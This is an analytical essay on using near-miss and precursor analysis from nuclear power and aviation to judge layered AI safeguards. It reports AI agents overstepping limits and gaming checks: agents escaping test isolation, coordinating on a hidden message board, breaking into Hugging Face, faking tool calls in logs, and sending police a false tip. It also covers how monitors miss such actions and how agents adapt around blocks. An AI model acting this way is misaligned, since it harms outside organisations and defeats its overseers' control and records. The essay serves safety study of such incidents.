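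Analysts of nuclear near misses treat a pump that worked as though it might have failed. *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment* (Kelly, Shen and colleagues, 2010) explains that the core was not damaged, so a model of the event exactly as it happened would always give a zero probability of core damage. Analysts therefore use the failure memory approach, which keeps the failures that occurred but treats the successes as partly luck. This differs from the but-for test, which imagines that a safeguard was absent.

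An event or condition is normally a precursor if its result is at least 1 in a million. At 1 in 10,000 it is an important precursor, and at 1 in 1,000 it is a significant one, which the NRC reports to Congress. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's July 2024 list is from 2002, when several faults at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio gave a result of 6 in 1,000. Three Mile Island is not on the list because that accident damaged the core.

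Hunter (2025) writes in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* that 165 reports produced 24 candidates and 9 precursors. The NRC added a tenth precursor for a generator failure that the operator had not described in such a report. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant scored 6 in a million and did not count as a precursor, while a loss of power at South Texas scored 4 in a million and did. This happened because the threshold for a reactor shutdown is higher at plants where a standard loss of normal cooling is riskier, and at Waterford it was 18 in a million. One faulty generator at Susquehanna counted as two precursors because it affected two reactors. Comparing counts between plants therefore requires knowing these rules.

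### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, winds of more than 100 miles per hour damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically, and two emergency diesel generators powered the safety equipment for about 25 hours. About ten hours after the storm, debris clogged a strainer in the cooling water supply for one generator. Operators bypassed the strainer, and the generator kept running.

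Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, set the probability of losing outside power to 1 and treated the strainer as clogged. Hunter also treated a fire pump as unavailable because it was under maintenance, and assumed that outside power could not return within 12 hours. Both generators had run throughout, but Hunter still included the chance that they could have failed.

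The estimated chance of core damage was 8 in 10,000, with a 90% range of 1 to 20 in 10,000. The largest share, about 35%, came from a scenario in which both generators and both high-pressure systems that supply water to the reactor fail, and power does not return within 30 minutes.

The plant also had portable generators and pumps for extreme events, known as FLEX equipment. Staff discussed moving it into position after the storm and decided not to. FLEX fails the but-for test for this event, since the plant got through the storm without using it. But if FLEX had not been available, the risk model's estimate would have been 78 in 10,000, about ten times as high.

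That 90% comes from the model's assumptions, which the storm did not test. Early data suggested that portable generators fail to start 3 to 10 times as often as permanent ones, and Hunter used a factor of three for the portable equipment. A factor of ten raises the estimate to 12 in 10,000, which would make the storm a significant precursor. The chances of human error in using the equipment were placeholder values, and multiplying them by five gives an estimate of 19 in 10,000.

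The storm provided much better evidence about shared causes. The same winds cut the outside power and sent debris into the cooling water intake. The generators needed that water for cooling, and the water system needed electricity from the generators. The NRC (2021) then studied eight other plants and found three features that would greatly reduce the risk: a way to bypass a clogged strainer, another source of cooling water, and an extra generator that does not need that water. Hunter also had to add the strainer bypass to the risk model. A near miss can improve a model even when it provides little evidence about how reliable a particular safeguard is.

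### A miss and a missing safeguard

The NRC treats equipment that has failed differently from equipment that is out for maintenance. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) gives an example with three diesel generators, any one of which is enough. Each has a 2.7% chance of failing while it runs. The table shows the chance that the plant loses all three in a way that involves a shared cause:

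| First generator | Chance of losing all three through a shared cause |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.010% |
| Out for planned maintenance | 0.025% |
| Failed | 0.39% |

The plant has two generators left in both of the last two rows. But a failure, unlike planned maintenance, is evidence of a problem the other two may share. If we add the chance that they fail for separate reasons, the totals are about 0.09% after maintenance and 0.46% after a failure.

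The same distinction explains why, in the earlier figures, 5% of the actions that monitor B misses leak, but only 1% of all actions leak when B is switched off. B and C tend to miss the same actions, so C's miss rate rises to 50% after a miss by B. When B is switched off, C's miss rate stays at 10%. An analyst who marked B as failed but left C at 10% would calculate a leak rate of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which is correct for a stack without B but five times too low for an action that B has missed.

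| Safeguard | Leak rate after it misses | Leak rate with it switched off |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 1% |

The two rates are equal for the filter because its misses are independent of the monitors' misses. An investigator judging how dangerous a particular miss was should use the first column, but a company deciding what to remove needs the second. The first column shows no difference between the filter and the monitors, although removing the filter causes far more leaks.

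Nobody can calculate the second column from a record of misses alone. B's leak rate when switched off has two parts:

1% = (10% × 5%) + (90% × 0.56%)

The first part covers the actions that B misses. The second covers the 900 that B normally catches, 5 of which would get past both A and C. The company can find those 5 only by running A and C on actions that B has caught, or by testing the stack without B.

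After a failure, engineers often test the remaining equipment to show that it does not have the same problem. The NRC does not let analysts use a successful test to lower the estimated risk from shared causes. Even after one generator fails, the chance that the others share the fault is small, so they will normally pass the test. In the invented stack, C catches half of the actions that B misses, so seeing C catch one of them is poor evidence that the two monitors have different weaknesses.

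The NRC's adjustment is only approximate. Kelly and colleagues describe, as an example, a generator that failed because of poor maintenance. The investigator wants to know how likely poor maintenance is to disable the second generator too. The usual figures combine failures from every cause, so the estimate may be too high or too low. They also cover only similar equipment within one system, although poor maintenance can affect a whole plant.

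### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, an airliner crashed into a mountain on its way to land near Washington. A few weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain. The near miss involved a problem with the wording of approach clearances. The National Academies' *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that this second airline had warned its own crews, but that other airlines never heard about the problem. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the airline had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which did not know what to do with the information.

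The FAA started its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The pilots' union said the FAA could not be the one to receive them, and NASA took on that role. The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report events they think made flying less safe.

NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA's *Business Rules* bar the agency from using the reports to punish people, except for accidents and crimes, which the system excludes. NASA had received more than 1.3 million reports by May 2017 (NASA, 2017). Fewer than 20% go into the searchable database. NASA staff also look for recurring problems and alert people who can fix them.

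Near-miss reports can reveal problems that no risk model contains. Suppose an employee reports that a monitor approved a harmful file transfer, and that she stopped it only because the recipient's name looked odd. Her report shows that the monitor can miss such a transfer and that a person caught this one. It may also explain why the monitor approved the transfer. It does not show how often the monitor misses harmful transfers, because nobody knows how many it checked or how many employees saw something similar and said nothing.

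A precursor analysis of the same event could estimate how likely the transfer was to succeed with and without the monitor. Comparing the two estimates would quantify the monitor's contribution, but only if the company had a good model of its stack of safeguards. The NRC has had decades to develop its models and collect failure data. A company with a new AI agent will probably learn more at first from its employees' accounts, which it can use to build a model later.

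### What the records leave out

The most serious misses may never reach the records. If the company in the invented example learns of a harmful action only when some safeguard catches it, its records will show 95 misses by B and no leaks, so its estimated leak rate after a miss by B will be zero instead of 5%. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many AI failures look enough like ordinary work for users and organizations to overlook them. Such failures would be missing from a near-miss database for the same reason they got past the safeguards.

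A safeguard can also be broken during an event without anyone noticing. In an NRC example, a reactor shuts down normally without needing a particular backup pump. Twenty days later the pump fails a test, and engineers find that it would not have worked during the shutdown either. NRC analysts therefore search other reports for failures that overlapped with the event. They can still miss some, because operators do not usually have to file a report when one of several redundant units fails.

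Near-miss counts also depend on how willing people are to report. The absence of reports to the FAA in 1975 did not mean that flying was safe. If employees become more willing to report, the count may double while the system stays the same. A manager who rewards teams for low counts will probably get fewer reports, whether or not safety improves.

The number of attempts is often unknown too. A safeguard B that misses 100 harmful actions has a miss rate of 10% if the agent attempted 1,000 and 1% if it attempted 10,000.

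Simple counts also give a minor event and a narrow escape the same weight. Hunter found that just 2 of the 74 nuclear precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of their total risk. On average, each of those two contributed more than 60 times as much risk as each of the others, so preventing dozens of typical precursors could still have left most of the decade's risk in place.

### Mistaking luck for resilience

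People can draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss even when they know all the facts. The decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed this in experiments published in 2008. Students, NASA staff and contractors read about a manager who skipped safety checks before the launch of an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission.

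The participants judged the manager about as favourably after the near miss as after the success, and less favourably after the failure. The manager had made the same decisions each time, and only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

In another experiment, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm or wait. All received the same figure for the chance that a severe storm would wreck the rover's wheels. Those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive.

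Surviving a near miss can be evidence of resilience when the risk is unknown, but the evidence is usually weak. Suppose a company is unsure whether 5% or 1% of the actions that B misses will leak. Twenty misses without a leak would happen 36% of the time at the higher rate and 82% at the lower one. Seeing them raises the odds of the lower rate over the higher one by a factor of only about 2.3. The rover's drivers already knew the risk, so they had even less reason to relax.

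How people describe a near miss also matters. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. The contexts included hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. "The filter stopped the transfer" and "both monitors missed the transfer" can describe the same event, so an incident report should include both facts.

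### Heinrich's ratio

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed in 1931 that among 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. If this ratio were fixed, a company could estimate its rate of serious accidents by counting harmless ones, and prevent serious accidents by reducing harmless ones.

Supporters argue that minor and serious accidents often have the same causes, so minor ones give early warning. Critics reply that nobody can check Heinrich's original records, and that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. Which view is right can depend on the hazard. Following the vehicle ahead too closely can cause both near collisions and crashes, but preventing paper cuts will not prevent falls from a roof.

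Recent trucking figures from Lytx, which sells safety technology to vehicle fleets, also suggest that the ratio changes. Near collisions fell by 23% in a year, according to The Trucker, while collision rates rose by 4% over the same period, according to Risk & Insurance's *Severe Collisions Decline While Distraction and Midday Risk Rise for Commercial Fleets* (2026). If both figures are rates, the number of near collisions per collision fell by about a quarter. The ratio of minor to serious accidents also changed, because risk from the more severe collisions fell by 3% while milder ones became more common.

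For layered safeguards, there is a stronger reason to doubt a fixed ratio. All three safeguards in the invented stack miss 10% of actions, but the numbers of near misses and leaks depend on how much their misses overlap:

| Overlap between misses | At least one miss, but no leak | Two misses and one catch | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 270 | 27 | 1 |
| As in the invented stack | 230 | 55 | 5 |
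| All three miss the same actions | 0 | 0 | 100 |

As the safeguards become more alike, the broad count of near misses falls and leaks increase. A manager who watched only that count would think the stack was getting safer. The count of double misses is a better warning sign at first, since it rises from 27 to 55, but it too falls to zero when all three safeguards miss the same actions.

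## AI incident reports as evidence about safeguards

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of incidents involving their own models. The fullest accounts cover the July break-in at Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the agents were being tested on whether they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving one another messages in a shared software service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

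METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two staff members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both research nonprofits. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's scoring worked. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

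### Which safeguards were running

| Safeguard | State during the test | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests | Switched off on purpose | Nothing |
| Production instructions and automatic review of risky actions | Absent | Nothing |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Absent | Nothing |
| Isolation from the internet and from other agents | On, bypassed | Refused some attempts |
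| The models' training | On | A few agents declined to take part |
| Security monitoring | On | Raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| On-call staff | On duty | Let the test continue in June, made repairs on 5 July, stopped the test on 19 July |
| Hugging Face's own defences | On, bypassed | Cut off the agents on 13 July |

The first three rows provide no evidence of how often those safeguards miss, because the safeguards weren't running. OpenAI switched off the classifiers so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. That was a reason to stop the classifiers from blocking actions, but they could still have run in shadow mode and alerted staff. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

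On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got through another way. The block delayed the agent by a few hours at most.

Training usually leaves no record when it prevents a failure, but in this case OpenAI had kept the agents' reasoning. METR found an agent that recognized the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Other agents objected to a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and METR credits ethical constraints with stopping the plan. These cases were exceptions, because of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

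### The warnings of May, June and early July

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cyber test and found that agents were using the shared service as a message board. However, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

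On 4 July, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it went down. An alert followed the next day, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt it, which erased the message board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, the agents had internet access and a message board again.

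OpenAI's detection worked each time, but its response fell short. The company says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen one in May and in June. Another monitor would have added little if its alerts had gone to people who lacked the same information. The 5 July repairs provided some protection, but only for two or three days.

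### What ended the activity

METR found that a large share of the agents stopped together at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. OpenAI's timeline has no entry for this. Activity had already fallen a lot when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

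OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert of 19 July came from separate activity against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the two events the next day, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of the stolen credentials that OpenAI's responders had found.

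We can therefore credit OpenAI's monitoring and staff with ending the attack on OpenAI, but not the one on Hugging Face. Even on 19 July, the first steps to stop the test came about five and a half hours after the alert, and in that time agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. If the mass stop on 12 July was an accident, luck may have limited the damage at Hugging Face more than any safeguard at OpenAI did.

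### Would the production guardrails have worked?

OpenAI claims in the technical report that the guardrails it uses in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day, repeats much of the evidence. It comes from four different checks:

| Guardrail | What OpenAI checked | Reported result | What detection would lead to |
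|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Models' answers in the same kind of test | Would have flagged the high-risk answers | A block |
| Production instructions and surrounding software | New test runs | Attacks on outside systems can fall more than 100-fold | Nothing, since these aim to change behaviour |
| Automatic review | A set of transcripts from the incident | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in each transcript | A block or a question to the user |
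| Reasoning monitor | Activity from the incident | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | A decision by staff |

OpenAI was right to check the guardrails against the incident itself instead of quoting the guardrails' usual test scores. In the hypothetical stack, for example, monitor C catches 90% of harmful actions overall but only half of those that A and B both miss.

The result for the classifiers is the least informative. The test asks models to exploit software, so a classifier that flags high-risk answers would probably flag agents for doing what OpenAI had assigned. Such a classifier might well have prevented the incident, but only by making the test impossible to run. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the attack's actions, although it did not assess this.

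The automatic reviewer judges individual actions, so it could in principle allow the test and still block the escape. OpenAI reports that the reviewer would have flagged "most" dangerous actions, but doesn't say how many transcripts OpenAI checked, what percentage "most" represents, or how many harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged.

The share of flagged actions is also the wrong thing to measure. A replay of a safeguard that blocks actions is valid only up to the first block, because the rest of the transcript follows from an action the safeguard would have stopped. It would be more useful to know when the reviewer would first have blocked something, and how much harm the agents had done by then.

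These agents rarely gave up, so they would probably have tried again after being blocked. If the reviewer misses 5% of attempts at a particular step and an agent makes 50 independent attempts, there is a 92% chance that at least one gets through. Because the agents shared their discoveries, one success could have been enough for hundreds of them.

OpenAI's test of its production instructions is better evidence about behaviour because the agents in new runs could respond to the change. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model it tested. It told METR that even its own researchers no longer had access to the research model behind most of the attack.

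A hundredfold reduction in each agent's risk can still leave a high overall risk when there are many agents. Suppose 1 agent in 100 would attack outside systems without the production instructions, and 1 in 10,000 would with them. A test with 10,000 agents would have a 63% chance of at least one attack. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. The calculation assumes that agents act independently, but messages from other agents changed some agents' decisions. One agent paused over whether to run unauthorized code at Hugging Face, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead.

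The claim about the reasoning monitor is the most convincing. A monitor that only reads what agents write doesn't interfere with them, so they would probably have behaved the same until staff responded. The main doubt is about hindsight. For its review of past runs, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognize the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, but it doesn't make clear whether its current monitor includes those improvements. If so, the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a new kind of escape.

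An alert also prevents nothing by itself:

P(prevented) = P(alert in time) × P(staff stop the run, given an alert) × P(the stop works, given the order)

OpenAI's claim covers only the first factor. If that factor were 95% and the other two were 80% each, the chance of prevention would be about 61%. The on-call staff let the test continue after the alert in June, so we can't assume that an alert on 10 July would have ended it.

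OpenAI has since changed its rules so that, after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the breach of 20 September, though, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work after its monitoring detected the problem. If the alert counted as one of the most severe, this was much slower than the rule requires.

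### What METR could check

METR's investigation can't show whether the guardrails would have worked. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, mainly about the models, their instructions and their behaviour, and excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's response. It also covered only 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the alert of 19 July. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify its claims.

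The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out deliberate deception. METR took no payment but accepted free use of the model, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that it notes every important removal.

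METR's findings also raise a question about the records OpenAI used for its replays. Agents had faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements seem to conflict, unless they refer to different logs or OpenAI did not count these cases. METR saw only small and obvious experiments, so the faked calls probably didn't change the main results. But a replay tests a safeguard only on the actions in the transcript, so a safeguard might do well on a false record and miss what the agent actually did.

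### Anthropic's replays and a lucky escape

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four earlier incidents in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems during cyber tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. As in OpenAI's test, the usual cyber safeguards were off.

Anthropic then tested several safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth:

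| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Reliably caught the behaviour |
| Cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Classifiers that review autonomous actions | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed one, involving Claude Mythos 5 |

This is more useful than a single claim about "guardrails" because it separates the safeguards and includes the failures. In the incident that the last monitor missed, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real, and the monitor accepted this reasoning. This was a common-cause failure, in which the same false belief caused both the model's training and the monitor to fail. A monitor that saw only the model's actions might have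 caught the problem.

The classifiers caught all three incidents, which shows that they can catch this sort of behaviour, but three incidents are too few to estimate how often they miss it. Even classifiers that missed 63% of such incidents would catch three out of three about 5% of the time.

CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported in its account of the first three incidents that an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The stop prevented further harm and could suggest that the model's training had worked. Anthropic also investigated whether the model deserved credit for stopping by rerunning it from points in the same transcript. It kept attacking in most of the reruns, so a company probably could not rely on it to stop again.

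Unlike a single log, reruns can measure this kind of luck. They can also show what might have helped. When Anthropic added clues to another model's transcript suggesting that nobody had authorized its attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The organizations that Claude entered were not a reliable backup. According to CyberScoop, two of the first three had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

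### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around limits on access to data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but this does not show whether any safeguard was responsible.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented witness account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), from a small news site, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had instructions not to submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The police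 said the tip was marked as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators.

No safeguard at Anthropic stopped the tip or raised an alarm at the time. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The only safeguard that may have kept detectives from wasting time on the false lead was a police spam filter, but they might have dismissed the tip anyway.

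The accounts also differ on what the filter did. Novaknown says the tip entered police records and only the email announcing it went to spam. If so, somebody could still have found the tip later and acted on it, so the filter delayed the harm without removing its source.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had already described a new classifier, which blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking doesn't depend on how quickly staff read their alerts, but a classifier designed to detect escapes may not flag a form when the test deliberately allows web use.

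Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and that the model took actions beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs. Models reached the internet in the OpenAI case and Anthropic's September cases too, but isolation was bypassed at OpenAI, misconfigured in the September cases, and absent by design in the institute's test. Counting all three as isolation failures would produce a meaningless miss rate.

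### What an incident record has to hold

Investigators need more than a description of the harm to work out which safeguard prevented or could have prevented it:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which safeguards were on, with their versions and settings | Separates a miss from a safeguard that wasn't running |
| Every safeguard's verdict, including "allowed" and "did not check" | Shows which safeguards had a chance to act |
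| Times of each action, alert, decision and stop | Shows whether detection came early enough |
| Who received each alert, what they knew and what they decided | Separates failures of detection from failures of response |
| What outside organizations did | Keeps the developer from taking credit for their work |
| How many runs the company searched, and how | Gives the number of chances for an incident to occur |
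| A secure copy of the model and its environment | Makes reruns possible |

Safeguards that raise no alarm are the easiest to leave out of an incident report. If a report shows only that monitor C raised no alarm, C may have been off, which is a reason to switch it on. It may also have checked the action and allowed it, which is a reason to improve C or look for a different kind of monitor.

The company also has to keep the logs where the agents can't alter them. In the Hugging Face incident, resets of the agents' workspaces erased parts of many transcripts, and METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

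The number of runs matters as much as the number of incidents. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or one for every 47,000. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and types of test those runs covered. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or one for every 120 million. The rate was lower because the second search included huge numbers of runs that had little chance of producing such an incident, not because the models had become thousands of times safer. Neither rate is much use without a description of the runs.

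Companies may need outside help to gather such records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it had no access to the main model and no mandate to study its training.

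### Reporting rules and near misses

The main laws on AI incidents concentrate on serious harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside tests designed to produce such behaviour, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This category could cover some near misses, but it is arguable whether it covers the Hugging Face agents, whose deception was aimed mainly at an automated scorer. The false police tip almost certainly falls outside it.

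The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, defined incidents more broadly. It would have counted some events that caused no harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if they gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

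The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models asks companies that report a serious incident to describe any safeguards that failed and to include related data on near misses. A near miss alone does not trigger a report.

In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs used exposed Hugging Face credentials without permission. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but wider reporting of the May incident could have given Hugging Face a reason to look for other exposed credentials before the agents found them.

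There are also good arguments against requiring companies to report every near miss. Reports can reveal weaknesses that nobody has repaired, which is one reason Anthropic did not name the organizations in its October report. Regulators could receive far more reports than they can read. The first stage of Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, but the second stage found no new incident of similar severity among them.

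The most serious objection is that a company can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident only after it found a set of transcripts it had missed while preparing material for METR. METR worried that a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Confidential reports, like those in aviation, would reduce this problem, but a company could still choose to search less.

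A narrower rule could require a confidential report whenever a model gets past its isolation or enters an outside system without permission, even if no one is harmed. It would have covered the events of late May and early July at OpenAI without requiring a report for every blocked command. It would probably have missed the police tip, since Anthropic had allowed the model to use public websites.

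## When the guarded system adapts to its safeguards

Removing monitor B from the invented stack adds 5 leaks, provided that the agent goes on attempting the same 1,000 actions and that the filter and monitor C go on giving the same verdicts. Marginal contributions, Shapley values and importance measures all rest on this assumption. An adaptive adversary, meaning a person or AI system that changes its behaviour in response to the safeguards it faces, breaks it. The effect of removing B then has two parts:

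change in leaks = (old attempts without B − old attempts with B) + (new attempts without B − old attempts without B)

Each term is a number of leaks. The first bracket is B's marginal contribution of 5, and the second is the effect of adaptation. Suppose the agent notices that B is gone and replaces 100 of its attempts with actions that only B would have caught. All 100 leak, along with about 9 of the other 900, so the total rises from 5 to 109. Removing B added 104 leaks, about twenty times its marginal contribution. But if the agent already knew which 5 actions get past the whole stack and attempted nothing else, every attempt would leak with or without B, so B would get no credit.

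### Human attackers and guarded AI systems

Human attackers work from outside the stack. They choose what to send, learn from each refusal, and can wait or move on to an easier target. A company can predict some attackers much better than others. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, contrast vandalism by large crowds, which produces plenty of data, with one-off attacks by hostile governments, which are nearly impossible to predict from past attacks.

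An AI agent can adapt to its safeguards during a task. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news account, describes how the safety company Trajectory Labs tested about 40 agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers asked the agents for the official answers to questions that did not exist, and told them never to stop or give up. The agents tried to get into the real website of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. When the researchers cut off their access, the agents regained it by another route, and after a further restriction one agent found another way to the site's content. The first block would appear in a log as a successful stop, although it only delayed the agents. Because the agents were told never to give up, the test shows what they can do under pressure but is poor evidence of how often they would persist in ordinary use.

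AI systems can also adapt to a safeguard through training, even if they don't know it exists. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If a monitor's alarms lower the score, training will favour good behaviour, but it will also favour bad behaviour that the monitor misses.

A company can study this kind of adaptation much more easily in a model than in a human attacker, because it can copy the model, rerun it and change its training. The company also needs to know why the model did something harmful. Anthropic points out that a model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes the problem and acts anyway. Only a model that recognizes the problem has a reason to look for a way around a monitor, although one that doesn't may still get past it by accident.

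### Three measurements of shared weakness

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed published in August 2026, tests seven safeguards around a language model against automated attacks that adapt to them. It separates three quantities that are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attack each safeguard separately, with a new search each time | Do the same harmful requests succeed against both? |
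| Joint failure | Give both safeguards the same input | Do both miss it? |
| Stack leakage | Attack all the safeguards together | How many harmful requests get through? |

The φ of 0.44 for monitors B and C measures joint failure, because both monitors checked the same actions. The other two quantities can be very different. Suppose an attacker has 100 harmful requests and can get 80 of them past one safeguard, and the same 80 past another by using different wordings. Shared vulnerability is then as high as possible, but if each safeguard catches every wording that works on the other, joint failure on those inputs is zero. An attack on both at once might find new wordings that get 30 of the requests past both safeguards, a number that could not be predicted from the other two measurements.

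Two safeguards can appear to share a vulnerability because some requests are easier to get answered than others. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack on the undefended model three times and compared which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. The average correlation (φ) between two runs was 0.62. They argue that the correlation between two safeguards must exceed this baseline before anyone can attribute the overlap to the safeguards.

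No pair of safeguards had a correlation (φ) measurably above the baseline. One of the seven safeguards was a guard model, an AI classifier trained to recognize harmful requests and answers. Among the 15 pairs without it, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the baseline, while the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094. The six pairs with the guard model had a φ near zero because it let almost nothing through in this attack. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model removed 71% of the average correlation among the 15 pairs without the guard model.

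These results don't show that the safeguards were independent. They are also weak evidence about safeguards that work, because most of the ones tested barely worked. When the researchers gave all seven the same 800 inputs, four left the model's own answer in place at least 770 times. Attacking two safeguards that do almost nothing is much like attacking the undefended model twice, so we should expect a φ of about 0.62. The joint failure measure has a similar problem. Two of the safeguards blocked none of the 800 inputs, so their correlation was 1, as it would be for any two safeguards that were switched off.

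Stack leakage is the quantity a company most needs, and the study found that it could not be worked out from separate tests. With the guard model removed, the other six safeguards gave these results:

| Method | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six separate success rates | 14% |
| Count the requests that succeeded against every safeguard separately | 47% |
| Attack all six together | 57% |

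The best of the six let through 65% when used alone. Based on the separate tests, the other five should have cut leakage by 17 percentage points, but they cut it by only 7.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards. Luck could explain much of it. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests against the undefended model, and the share that would succeed in both of two runs is:

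0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

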